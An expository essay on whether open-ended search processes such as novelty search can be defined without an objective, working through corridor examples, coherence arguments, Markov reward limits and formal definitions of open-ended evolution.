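# Open-Ended and Objective-Driven Processes: Can Open-Endedness Be Defined Without a Destination?

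## What an objective is and what it means to search without one

An open-ended process keeps producing things that are new and worth attention, with no finishing point. Biological evolution is the usual example. Over several billion years, single cells gave rise to everything from photosynthesis to human brains, and the process continues. An objective-driven process works towards a result that someone has stated. For example, an engineer asks for the lightest bridge that will carry a given load, and a program tries designs until one is good enough. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) draws the same contrast, describing closed-ended work as work whose task, vocabulary, objective and verifier (the check that separates right answers from wrong ones) are all settled before it begins.

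The contrast matters to people who want computers to invent things. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that pursuing an ambitious goal seldom reveals the steps needed to reach it, and that the most inventive processes known, including natural evolution, have no final goal. They propose a program that looks for novelty instead. Critics answer that novelty is then the program's goal. This dispute is hard to follow, let alone settle, while "objective" has several meanings.

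Open-ended and objective-driven processes can both work by variation and selection. A process here is anything that produces items, called artifacts, one after another, usually by varying earlier ones and keeping some. Artifacts can be organisms, pictures, robot controllers or theorems. Variation makes new artifacts out of old ones, and selection determines which of them stay and get varied in turn. An evolutionary algorithm does this in software by repeatedly copying a population of candidates with random changes and keeping some of the results. The argument about objectives is mostly about how a process selects which artifacts to keep.

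### Four meanings of "the objective"

Sometimes "objective" means a destination, which is an end state or set of end states that someone names in advance and at which the process would be complete. The exit of a maze is one example. Lehman and Stanley use the word this way when they write that nature does not aim at any point or set of points in the space of organisms, whereas the objective of an evolutionary algorithm usually is such a point or set. The essay *The ground of optimization* bases its definition of an optimizing system on the same idea. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it. The definition applies whether or not anyone has written down a score.

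In most of computer science, though, the aim is to get the best score. An objective function is a rule, fixed in advance, that scores each artifact on its own and in the same way at all times. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the textbook form, in which a function f assigns a real number to each choice in a set X, and optimisation is the search for the choice x* at which f is highest (or lowest). In evolutionary computation, the objective function is called a fitness function.

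An objective function can lack a destination, or have one without guiding the search toward it. Experimenters who want a two-legged robot to walk as far as it can in 15 seconds have an objective function, distance, but no particular distance counts as arrival. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, a robotic arm pushes a ball, and the fitness score records only whether the ball lands in the goal. The destination is clear, but the score doesn't measure progress toward it.

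A selection criterion is any rule a process uses to select what to keep. It can be an objective function or a rule whose result depends on what came before, such as "keep this if nothing like it has turned up yet". Applying that novelty rule requires a record of earlier artifacts, and an artifact that passes today may fail tomorrow if a near-copy has been produced in the meantime.

An objective can also be the purpose of whoever runs the process, which need not appear anywhere inside the process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for anything; its designer searched among possible tools. The paper calls a system an "optimizer" only if the system itself searches for whatever scores high on an objective function represented inside it, so a system doesn't qualify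 just because its results serve somebody's objective.

Even a search for novelty has purposes of this outside kind. In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) hold that such a search has "meta-objectives" even though it sets no objective function in advance. The searcher wants to reach far across the space of possibilities without leaving large holes in it, and more effort on one aim leaves less for the other. Both aims concern the whole collection of finds and don't measure how good a single find is.

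### A robot in a corridor

A small example shows how these meanings differ. A robot moves along a straight corridor whose exit is at position 0. A controller drives it for a fixed time, and the experimenter records only where it stops. Three earlier runs ended at 1, 2 and 9. Variation produces two new controllers, whose runs end at 1.5 and 5, and only one can be kept.

The destination is position 0, and a natural objective function is closeness to it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a function of this form for a robot in a maze, subtracting the robot's final distance from the goal from a constant. With a constant of 10, the run at 1.5 scores 8.5 and the run at 5 scores 5, so the process keeps the controller that stopped at 1.5. The calculation doesn't use the three earlier runs.

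Novelty search, an algorithm that keeps artifacts for behaving differently from earlier ones, scores each artifact by its sparseness, which is its average distance from its nearest neighbours among those already found. If sparseness is calculated from two neighbours, the run at 1.5 scores 0.5, because it is 0.5 from both the run at 1 and the run at 2. The run at 5 is 3 from the run at 2 and 4 from its next nearest neighbour (the runs at 1 and 9 tie), so it scores 3.5. Novelty search keeps the run at 5, although it ended more than three times as far from the exit as the run at 1.5.

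| Run ends at | Distance to exit | Distances to 1, 2 and 9 | Sparseness (two neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| 0 (the exit itself) | 0 | 1, 2, 9 | 1.5 |

The bottom row shows a hypothetical run in which the robot reaches the exit. Its sparseness score would have been 1.5, well below that of the robot that stopped in mid-corridor. Moving the exit to 7 would reverse the ranking by distance, since 5 would then be the closer of the two, but it would not change any sparseness score.

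Now suppose the algorithm stores the run that stopped at 5, and a later controller also stops at 5. The later controller's two nearest neighbours are 0 and 3 away, so its sparseness is 1.5, compared with 3.5 for the first. Its distance to the exit is still 5. Sparseness depends on the record of stored runs as well as the artifact, while an objective function depends only on the artifact. The experimenter may still have the same purpose of getting a robot out of the corridor.

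### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced the algorithm with this measure of sparseness:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here x is the new artifact, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, k is the number of neighbours, which the experimenter settles by trial, and dist measures how differently two artifacts behave. (The original paper starts the sum at i = 0, which would count one neighbour too many. Doncieux and colleagues print it from 1 to k.)

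The rest is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with sparseness in place of fitness. In the plain version that Doncieux and colleagues use, the program begins with random controllers and an empty archive, which stores earlier artifacts for measuring novelty. Each generation, it creates a batch of mutated offspring, runs them, and records their behavior. It then scores the novelty of both parents and offspring against the population, the offspring and the archive together. It copies a few offspring into the archive and keeps the most novel individuals as the next population. For a maze, they used a population of 100, 200 offspring and a k of 15. They had to choose when to stop because no level of novelty counts as enough, and they set the limit at 1,000 generations.

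In the full algorithm, neighbours can come from the current batch as well as the archive, so the corridor scores would shift slightly, but their order would stay the same. The run at 5 would have the other new run, 3.5 away, as its second neighbour and would score 3.25.

The archive stores some of the behaviours the search has already found. In the 2008 version, a behaviour enters the archive when its sparseness exceeds a minimum threshold; with a threshold of 1, the run at 5 would enter and the run at 1.5 would not. Other versions store randomly chosen offspring. Without an archive, a behaviour would count as new whenever it differed from the current population. If all the robots had drifted to the far end of the corridor, the near end would count as new again, and the search could alternate between the two ends forever. Lehman and Stanley point to the archive when they distinguish novelty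 search from a random walk, which can retrace its steps without penalty.

Novelty search measures distance in a behaviour space, which is made up of the features of behaviour that the designer has chosen to measure. In the corridor, the only feature is the final position, so two controllers that stop at the same place count as the same, however they got there. This keeps the search manageable because it reduces an endless supply of possible controllers to a limited range of stopping places. A bad choice of features can ruin the search. Doncieux and colleagues give the case of a designer who records the direction a maze robot faces at the end instead of where it stands. A robot that turned on the spot could then produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze. Even a search with no objective function therefore depends on someone deciding beforehand which differences count. Lehman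 and Stanley accept this, and say that the novelty measure, like a fitness function, has to fit the domain.

The measure also doesn't provide a way to make something new. The program mutates controllers, but sparseness compares their behaviours, and the program has no method for constructing a controller that will stop at 6. It has to mutate the controllers it already has and see where the new ones stop.

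### Deception and stepping stones

The main reason to ignore a goal one actually has is deception, which occurs when raising the score leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley use the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart, so that escaping begins with the less obvious move of pushing them together. A maze is also deceptive if it has a dead end just behind the wall from the exit. A robot there has an excellent score, and almost every small change to its controller makes the score worse. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition was technical and concerned small genetic building blocks that fail to combine into the best solution. Lehman and Stanley more loosely call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This wording makes it easy to blame the objective function for any failure,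 though they grant that the encoding of solutions and the method of mutation matter too. Under either definition, deception requires a goal as well as a score, because a score can be misleading only if there is somewhere in particular one wants to get.

A search guided by a deceptive score discards stepping stones, which are artifacts that lead to later ones, often without resembling them. Humans, for example, look very little like their flatworm ancestors. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) imagine a search that finds a precursor to wings and discards it because it does not yet improve performance on the task. On the website Picbreeder, visitors breed images by picking the variants they like and building on what others have published, so each image has a complete family tree. Lehman and Stanley report that the close ancestors of a picture that looks like a car mostly do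 not look like cars; people had kept them because they liked something else about them. No one can tell in advance which artifacts will be stepping stones, so novelty search uses novelty as a stand-in and keeps whatever is different. This works in some mazes but fails in one that opens on to an empty plain, where a robot can always end somewhere new by wandering off.

### Where the idea came from

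Novelty search grew out of artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in software. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs competed for resources on a virtual computer, and parasites appeared, followed by programs immune to them. Larry Yaeger's Polyworld put simulated creatures into a flat landscape, where they began to flock and forage though no one had programmed those behaviours. Neither world had an objective beyond survival and reproduction. Stanley and colleagues recall that their builders usually hoped to start the kind of continuing invention seen in natural evolution, rather than to solve a particular problem. Both systems produced surprises for a while and then slowed down.

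By 2008, machine learning faced the problem that objectives could mislead a search, while artificial-life worlds without objectives stopped producing anything new. Lehman and Stanley offered one remedy for both problems. They started from Russell Standish's 2003 remark that the issue of open-ended evolution comes down to asking when an evolutionary system will continue to produce novel forms. They reasoned that a program could search for novel forms directly, instead of relying on a simulated ecology that might not produce them. They expected complexity to follow because there are only so many simple ways to behave, and once a search has used those up, any new behavior has to be more complicated.

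They acknowledged that the proposal departed from the more widely accepted notion of open-endedness, which was the prolonged production of *adaptive* traits, ones that help their bearers survive. Novelty search does not require traits to be adaptive. In support, they cited a view they called controversial among biologists, that natural selection does not drive the growth of complexity and sometimes holds it back. The advantage of the proposal was that open-endedness could apply beyond artificial worlds, to any domain in which someone could say how different two behaviours are.

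### Two open questions

Any process that keeps some artifacts and drops others has a selection criterion, so a definition of "no objective" has to say which criteria count as objectives and why. Novelty search, for example, selects for high values of a numerical measure, sparseness. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats it as replacing one objective, task performance, with another, behavioural novelty, and proposes a system in which novelty is only a by-product. Selection criteria can remain even without a fitness function. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) removes the fitness function from a software world and describes the result as free of designer-specified objectives, yet the organisms must still meet resource limits and outdo one another on measures such as energy efficiency, and an archive brings back old types when novelty runs low.

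The other question is whether open-endedness requires the absence of an objective, however one defines that absence. The absence is evidently not sufficient. In 7 of Sharma's 12 runs, evolution stayed active by the study's own measure after the fitness function was gone, but the complexity of the organisms levelled off in all seven. The study is small, and the levelling off may be specific to the world it used. It is harder to say whether the absence is necessary, because that depends on what open-endedness is, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds that the field still has no rigorous definition. The definition it proposes depends on whether ever better performance keeps requiring new information, so it includes an objective but no destination.

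## Whether seeking novelty is itself an objective

The usual objection to calling novelty search a search without objectives has four steps. First, a process that keeps some artifacts and drops others ranks the kept ones above the dropped ones. Second, giving higher numbers to higher ranks turns any such ranking into a score. Third, a process that keeps whatever ranks highest therefore maximises that score. Fourth, maximising a score means having an objective. The second and third steps are immediate for novelty search, because it already selects artifacts by a score, their sparseness.

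Lehman and Stanley list the claim that novelty is itself an objective among four common objections to their method, and they answer it partly by looking at how the word is used. They write that objectives in evolutionary computation have for years described areas of the search space where the experimenter wants the search to go. Novelty favours no area, keeps changing during the search, and has little to do with the experimenter's actual goal. They expect people to keep arguing about the word "objective", but they think scientific language should help to mark the difference. A critic can accept all of this and still say that sparseness is a score and that the program maximises it. The remaining questions are what kind of score sparseness is, and whether saying that a program maximises a score rules anything out.

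### Novelty as a goal and as a means

Decision theory offers another way to put the objection. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, four conditions on an agent's preferences between outcomes, including gambles. Given any two options, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them. Its preferences must not form a cycle. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. And if it ranks three options, it must be indifferent between the middle one and some gamble between the best and the worst. An agent that meets all four conditions is called coherent, and it acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and sought the highest expected utility.

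Vendrov asks in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* whether Lehman and Stanley's results count against the expectation that capable agents will be coherent and will protect their goals. He suggests that if they are right, incoherent processes that chase novelty will reliably outcompete coherent agents with stable goals. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, replies that the axioms of rational agency don't forbid pursuing novelty. He adds that agents seeking power for other purposes would also look for novelty, because they can expect learning to increase their power. Judging, he says, from the paper's abstract, Demski argues that the methods that lost to novelty search did so because they could not plan. They tried only to raise their score at the next step, so they could not discover that exploring now would raise it later. Bayesian optimisation, which picks each trial partly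 for the information it will bring, reduces this handicap. He also argues that a coherent agent shown any proof that incoherent search wins would be persuaded to use it as a tool.

Vendrov doubts that last step. He replies that if the incoherent processes really are better, coherent agents won't last long enough to use them, and will more or less dissolve into them. A coherent agent is a precise kind of algorithm and isn't by definition the best agent. Meeting the axioms protects an agent against a series of bets that is certain to lose it money, but he would not use scarce computing power to make that protection near-perfect, and organisms from bacteria to humans get by without it. He adds that the Bayesian account has enough free parameters that someone could redescribe almost any successful algorithm afterward as an approximation to it.

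Demski says that whether evolution with scarce computing power produces long-term planners would depend on the objective function. He proposes keeping the Bayesian ideal as the standard and searching for a search policy that does well by it, counting both speed and the quality of decisions. Vendrov asks what would follow if a novelty-driven search for novelty-driven policies did even better.

Demski's remark about means concerns agents that already have some other goal, and more information can stop being useful to them. A planner who knows where the corridor's exit is and how to reach it gains nothing by sending a robot somewhere else. Novelty search would keep sending robots to unvisited places because the exit isn't part of its rule. So the remark explains why someone with an objective might run novelty search, but doesn't settle whether novelty search itself has one. His claim that a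 taste for novelty can be consistent is more relevant to the definition, but it needs checking because novelty search seems inconsistent at first.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose a process searches a corridor that runs both ways from a starting point at 0, and measures sparseness as the distance to the single nearest neighbour. The archive holds only 0. Variation produces one controller that stops at 4 and another that stops at −3. The process keeps one of them, adds it to the archive, and is then given the same choice again.

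| Archive | Sparseness of 4 | Sparseness of −3 | Novelty search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Suppose a fixed function f scored each stopping place on its own and gave both of these results. The choice in the upper row requires f(4) > f(−3), and the choice in the lower row requires f(−3) > f(4). No function can satisfy both, so sparseness is not an objective function. This is what Lehman and Stanley mean when they say that novelty is relative to what the search has already met.

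A function of the archive A and the new artifact x together has no such trouble:

$$F(A, x) = \min_{a \in A} |x - a|$$

This rule stays the same after the process archives 4, and only its input changes. The preferences seemed contradictory because "stop at 4" was treated as one outcome, but stopping at a first 4 and stopping at a second 4 are different outcomes. Distinguishing them removes the conflict, so Demski is right that someone could hold these preferences coherently.

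The reversal doesn't show that the process lacks an end point. A stamp collector filling an album prefers a missing stamp to a second copy of one already in it. If the collector had bought the other stamp first, the preference would be reversed. Assigning each stamp a fixed value can't describe these preferences, because they depend on which stamps the collector already has. But the album has a finite number of spaces, so the collector can still complete it.

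Novelty search's rule ranks only the next addition to the archive, so the formula for F does not mean that the search maximises some quality of everything it has found. Suppose the corridor now runs from 0 to 12, both ends are in the archive, two runs are left, and the program can reach any position. Novelty search takes 6, which is 6 from either end, and then 3 or 9, leaving one stretch of 6 unvisited. A planner who wanted to avoid large holes, one of the aims that Bowman and Grindrod attribute to the searcher, would take 4 and 8 and leave no gap longer than 4. With a third run, novelty search would do as well as the planner. A person who runs novelty search for coverage therefore has a purpose that the rule serves imperfectly.

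### Why a score over histories proves little

The critic can now object that novelty search maximises a function of histories, but so does every other process. Shah shows this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* with a construction that works for any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does after each possible history h. The utility function U(h, a) equals 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise. The policy receives 1 at every step and a policy that departs from it receives less, so the agent perfectly maximises this function whatever it does.

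The construction does not require an agent. A program that keeps every third artifact, whatever it is, maximises a function that equals 1 when the program keeps every third artifact and 0 otherwise. For a record of a single run, an even cruder function is enough, one that equals 1 on the history that happened and 0 on all others. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same general point, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence because a utility function could rate that history above all others.

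The axioms allow this. Most of them concern gambles, as Shah notes, and in a world without chance they require little more than transitive preferences over outcomes. If the outcomes are whole histories, an observer who sees the agent choose one history over another can always rank the chosen one higher.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reasoning to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah's reasoning also defeats the last step of the objection to novelty search. If every selection rule maximises some function of histories, then having such a function can't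 distinguish objective-driven processes from others.

Sparseness gives the critic a better argument than Shah's function does. Shah's function copies the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so nobody can write it down without already knowing the whole policy. Sparseness is a short formula that the experimenter chooses before the run, and it predicts which artifact the program will keep from a batch nobody has yet seen. But this shows only that novelty search has a selection criterion fixed in advance, and the every-third-artifact program has one too. If every such criterion counted as an objective, the phrase "open-ended process without an objective" would describe almost nothing, at least among computer programs, since they all follow some rule. A useful test has to count some rules as objectives and exclude others.

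### Does the search tend towards a target?

Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* supplies such a test, because it depends on where a system goes, not on what anyone could say about its utility. To pass, a system must move toward a small set of target states from many starting points, even when disturbed. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer.

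Many systems fail this test. Moving one ball while the balls are bouncing around a billiard table changes where they all come to rest. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. The water in a capped bottle remains in a small set of configurations, but it started there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. A tree passes, even though its target set includes countless full-grown shapes. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree keeps growing towards another shape in that set.

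For novelty search, the answer depends on what counts as the configuration. If it is the place where the latest robot stopped, the search resembles the billiard table, because changing one archive entry can send the next robots to another part of the corridor, and they have no place they return to.

The answer can change if the configuration is the whole archive. Suppose the corridor is 10 units long and the search uses one nearest neighbour and a threshold of 1, so that a run enters the archive only if it ends more than 1 unit from where every stored run ended. The archive can then hold at most ten entries, because eleven places more than 1 unit apart would need more than 10 units of corridor. Eventually no new run qualifies, provided that mutation can reach every part of the corridor. If someone deletes half the entries, the search fills the gaps again. The system ends up with a full archive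 from many starting points and despite disturbance, which makes it an optimising system in Flint's sense. Nobody specified a full archive as the destination, and the experimenter may not know what one would look like. This is one reason to ask what novelty search converges to, whatever its designers intended.

The test is harder to apply in an endless corridor, where no archive is ever full. In Flint's example of a person earning money, the target is a high bank balance. Flint notes that this has no upper bound, so the system follows a continuous gradient and has no fixed point. If "more money" can serve as a target, a defender of the objection could propose "more archive entries" as one too. Whether that is legitimate remains unsettled, because the definition doesn't specify how small a target set must be relative to the set of starting points. Under the definition, though, "more entries"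 isn't a state in which the process would be finished, unlike the square root of 2.

Natural evolution raises the same difficulty. The essay refers in passing to life on Earth as an optimising system that would die if pushed far enough. But a target that covers everything evolution has produced would have to be about as loose as "life goes on", and the bottle and its cap are disqualified because they merely stay inside a set of states. A later commenter in the thread that Vendrov began similarly suggests that a growing mind may meet a growing world, with more and more projects open to it and perhaps no single direction throughout. The commenter offers this briefly and calls it vague, but Flint's test would not count such a process as optimising, because its target set would keep expanding along with the options.

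### Rewards for single steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a reward. Shah's construction shows that this is easy to satisfy if rewards may depend on the entire past. The hypothesis is a much stronger claim if each reward must depend only on the current step (a Markov reward). Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed with Markov rewards.

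One simple case has two states and two actions, left and right, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. A policy can do this by going left in the first state and right in the second, or the reverse. For a step-by-step reward to make both of these policies optimal, left and right must each be a best action in both states. But then going left in both states is also optimal, as is going right in both, and the task rules out those two policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general principle that a set of policies is the optimal set for some step-by-step reward only if the best actions can be listed separately for each state, with every combination of them also in the set.

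"Always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason on a grid whose states are positions. Abel and colleagues also give the example of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and the reward can't depend on that.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a suitable reward. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The trend may still be relevant here, because preferring variety means preferring policies that differ from one another.

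Bowling and colleagues make it possible to test novelty directly. They show that preferences satisfying the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms fit step-by-step rewards exactly when they also satisfy a fifth, which the authors call temporal γ-indifference. The utility u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h must then take the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to what follows.

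An agent could value a history by the number of different places where its robots stopped. This agent satisfies the four original axioms, since it maximises the expected value of a fixed utility. The one-run histories "4" and "−3" are each worth 1. If a run that stops at 4 is added before each of them, "4, 4" is still worth 1, but "4, −3" is worth 2. The formula requires two histories of equal worth to remain equal when the same first step precedes both, so no choice of r and γ fits this agent. A preference for new places can therefore be coherent even though no step-by-step reward represents it.

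This result is more precise than the general remark that novelty is relative, but it doesn't separate processes with objectives from processes without them. "Always move in the same direction" is plainly an objective, and it fails the test too. The test detects a need for memory. If the agent can observe a record of all its earlier stopping places at each step, a reward for new places becomes possible, because the current observation includes the history needed to identify them.

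Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent of limited capacity may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history. Novelty search has a related problem, because comparisons with its archive become slower as the archive grows. Lehman and Stanley say that suitable data structures speed up the comparisons, and that experimenters have often been able to limit the archive's size without harming the search.

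### A pass mark in place of a score

The objection is much weaker against a minimal criterion than against novelty search, which computes a number and looks for high values. Any artifact that meets the criterion may reproduce, and exceeding it brings no advantage. The critic can still write the criterion as a score, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but this score doesn't rank the artifacts that pass, so it can't be used to predict which of them the process will produce next. Ordinary optimisation would be complete once it found an artifact with the highest possible score, whereas a process with a minimal criterion can begin with such artifacts and continue indefinitely.

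In 2014, Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions as necessary for open-ended evolution. The first is the minimal criterion, a non-trivial requirement that individuals must meet before they can reproduce. Second, the appearance of new individuals must create new ways of meeting it. Third, individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. Fourth, the size and complexity they can reach must have no limit in principle. To test these ideas, they built an artificial world called Chromaria, where coloured creatures may reproduce if they settle in a place that matches their colours. A settled creature becomes part of the surroundings, so its colours give later creatures new ways to meet the same criterion.

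In 2017 Brant and Stanley turned the idea into a search algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution. It evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of robot controllers. A controller may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one controller solves it. The algorithm uses no archive of behaviours and doesn't measure novelty, but a single run produced a wide range of mazes and of routes through them. Even the score of 1 or 0 no longer depends on the artifact alone. A controller that can solve only one of the current mazes passes, but the same controller would fail if that maze were removed.

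The critic replies that computers and planets have limited room. While the process can keep everything that passes, passing is enough to survive. Once the places run out, each addition forces a removal, and lineages that pass more often take over, as they would under a fitness function, even though nobody wrote one. Suppose there are 100 places, shared equally by two types of controller, and each parent has one child per round. Nine out of ten children of type A pass, compared with six out of ten of type B. After one round there are 95 of type A and 80 of type B, and the process removes 75 at random to return to 100. Type A now holds about 54% of the places. Each further round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.9/1.6, on average, so after ten rounds A holds about 85%.

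The reply is correct about competition, but less successful as a defence of the claim that every process has an objective. In this example, controllers spread by reliably producing children that pass. A controller that solves its maze in half the time gains nothing unless its children also pass more often. The pass rates of 0.9 and 0.6 depend on the particular set of mazes. As new mazes arrive, B's children may become the more reliable ones, reversing the ranking as happened in the corridor. The score that would describe the competition therefore changes with the population.

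Reproduction is the obvious candidate for a hidden objective in natural evolution. Lehman and Stanley reject it because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single-celled ones, so what looks like progress would be a loss by that measure. But this comparison does not rule out strong selection for reproduction within each way of life. Whales compete mainly with other whales and with animals that eat the same food, so a whale lineage can outbreed its rivals while reproducing far more slowly than bacteria. The comparison does show that evolution from bacteria to whales has not been a steady increase in reproductive speed. Lehman and Stanley's suggestion that much innovation comes from founding new ways of life fits this better, because an organism that finds an unoccupied niche escapes existing competition for a time.

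A minimum criterion doesn't guarantee novelty. A population of nearly identical mazes, each solved by nearly identical controllers, meets the criterion in every generation and may never produce anything different.

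## Definitions by endless novelty, and the part of the observer

A definition of open-endedness can exclude a population that never produces anything different by requiring novelty. Older definitions do this loosely. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) collect several in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, including one from 1999 by Taylor, who describes an open-ended system as one that keeps evolving new forms instead of halting at an optimal or stable position. This rules out a destination but doesn't explain what makes a form new. Soros and colleagues report that the field still has no agreed measure of open-endedness and that novelty is nearly impossible to separate from its context.

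Three definitions published since 2016 are more exact, and none names a goal. Three simple processes show how the definitions differ: a counter that goes 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, a television showing noise, and a television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels. All three processes keep changing, but few people would call any of them open-ended.

### Outlasting an isolated system

A finite machine that follows one fixed rule must eventually repeat itself. Three lamps, each on or off, have 2³ = 8 joint states. If a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, some state must recur within eight steps, and from then on the lamps repeat the same cycle. The upper limit on the time before a state recurs is the Poincaré recurrence time, which is t_P = 2^w for w lamps.

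In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) use this limit to define open-ended evolution. They divide a system into two interacting parts, called the organism and the environment, though neither has to be alive. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules it follows, take longer than t_P to start repeating. It shows innovation if no isolated system with the same possible states and one fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. Open-ended evolution requires both.

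The innovation requirement is meant to exclude cases like Rule 30, a well-known rule for updating a row of cells. Under Rule 30, a short section of a long row can go longer without repeating than an isolated row of the same length could, but only because neighboring cells affect its edges. A longer isolated row under the same rule would produce the same patterns, so the section is unbounded but not innovative.

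The definition depends on choices that someone has to make, although it doesn't mention an observer. A closed, finite, deterministic system can never qualify, so someone must decide where the organism ends and the environment begins. Someone must also list the fixed rules to compare the organism with. In an illustration by Adams and colleagues, a system with six states switches between two rules, α and β. It goes from state 3 to 5, 6, 4 and 1, then returns to 5 and repeats. This cycle of four states is shorter than the limit of six, so the evolution is not unbounded. The sequence still counts as innovation because neither α nor β alone produces it.

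Yet a single fixed rule could produce the sequence, by sending 3 to 5, 5 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 1 and 1 to 5. The sequence counts as innovative only because that rule is not on the list. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their experiments, which use a list of 256 rules. They expect that fewer cases would count as innovative if they were compared with every fixed rule. A sequence that no fixed rule could produce must contain a state that is followed by different states at different times.

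Their experiments used rows of three to seven cells, each holding 0 or 1, and let the rule that updates the row change over time. The change depended on the row's own state and rule as well as the environment in one version, on the environment alone in another, and on random noise in a third. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both requirements. In the left-hand version, the environment was as wide as the row.

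| Cells in the row | Own state and environment | Environment alone | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs with eight cells in the versions driven only by the environment or by noise. Rows that used their own state produced open-ended runs more often as the environment grew, reaching 5.34% for seven cells with an environment two and a half times as wide. They conclude that only this use of a row's own state continues to work as systems get larger.

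The figures for noise are low largely because of how the authors scored it. Once all the cells in a row are alike, each has the same neighbours and gets the same new value, so the row can only switch between all 0s and all 1s. Every noise-driven run ended this way, and the authors used the time to reach this state in place of the time before repetition. But the switching is random and doesn't settle into a repeating cycle, and neither do the random rule changes that cause it. Under the definition as written, these runs would be unbounded.

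A television showing noise would also pass, if the source of the noise counts as its environment. Its pictures don't settle into a cycle, and no fixed rule could produce them, because different pictures can follow the same one. The switched television passes for the same reason. Three lamps that count in binary from 0 to 7 and then start again fail, because they repeat after eight states, and a fixed rule can go that long without repeating.

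In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a looser form of the test to a four-legged robot that moves around an office building and sets its own daily goals from a description of its personality. Their criterion is unbounded evolution alone, and they reason that the robot meets it if it keeps generating different goals and never repeats a trajectory. But a physical robot will hardly ever trace exactly the same path twice, even if it only walks to its charger and back, so whether it has done anything new depends on which differences count.

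### Something new, sooner or later

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. They found that earlier definitions of open-ended learning combined many properties, such as autonomy and the ability to form abstractions, and they wanted to isolate one. In their definition, a process generates items called tokens. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which it generates a token that is new to that observer. The observer can be a person or a program with a measure of novelty.

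The process must therefore generate infinitely many different tokens, because at least one new token appears after any given time. So the definition excludes a learner that switches forever among a finite set of strategies.

The definition doesn't exclude counting, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge with the example of an agent whose goals are to count to ever higher numbers. They also describe a machine that must travel at ever higher speeds approaching its maximum. Its targets might be 90%, 99% and 99.9% of top speed, each different from the last, while the machine hardly goes any faster.

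Sigaud and colleagues attribute these cases to naive observers and suggest two remedies. The first is a more demanding observer, who could require tokens to be substantially or interestingly new, though this brings back the question of what those words mean. The second is to require the process to generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals, so that a robot might progress from goals about speed to goals about building. They concede that new kinds of goal can be trivial too. Taylor, in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, makes a related distinction between exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness, by how each relates to the space of possible behaviours.

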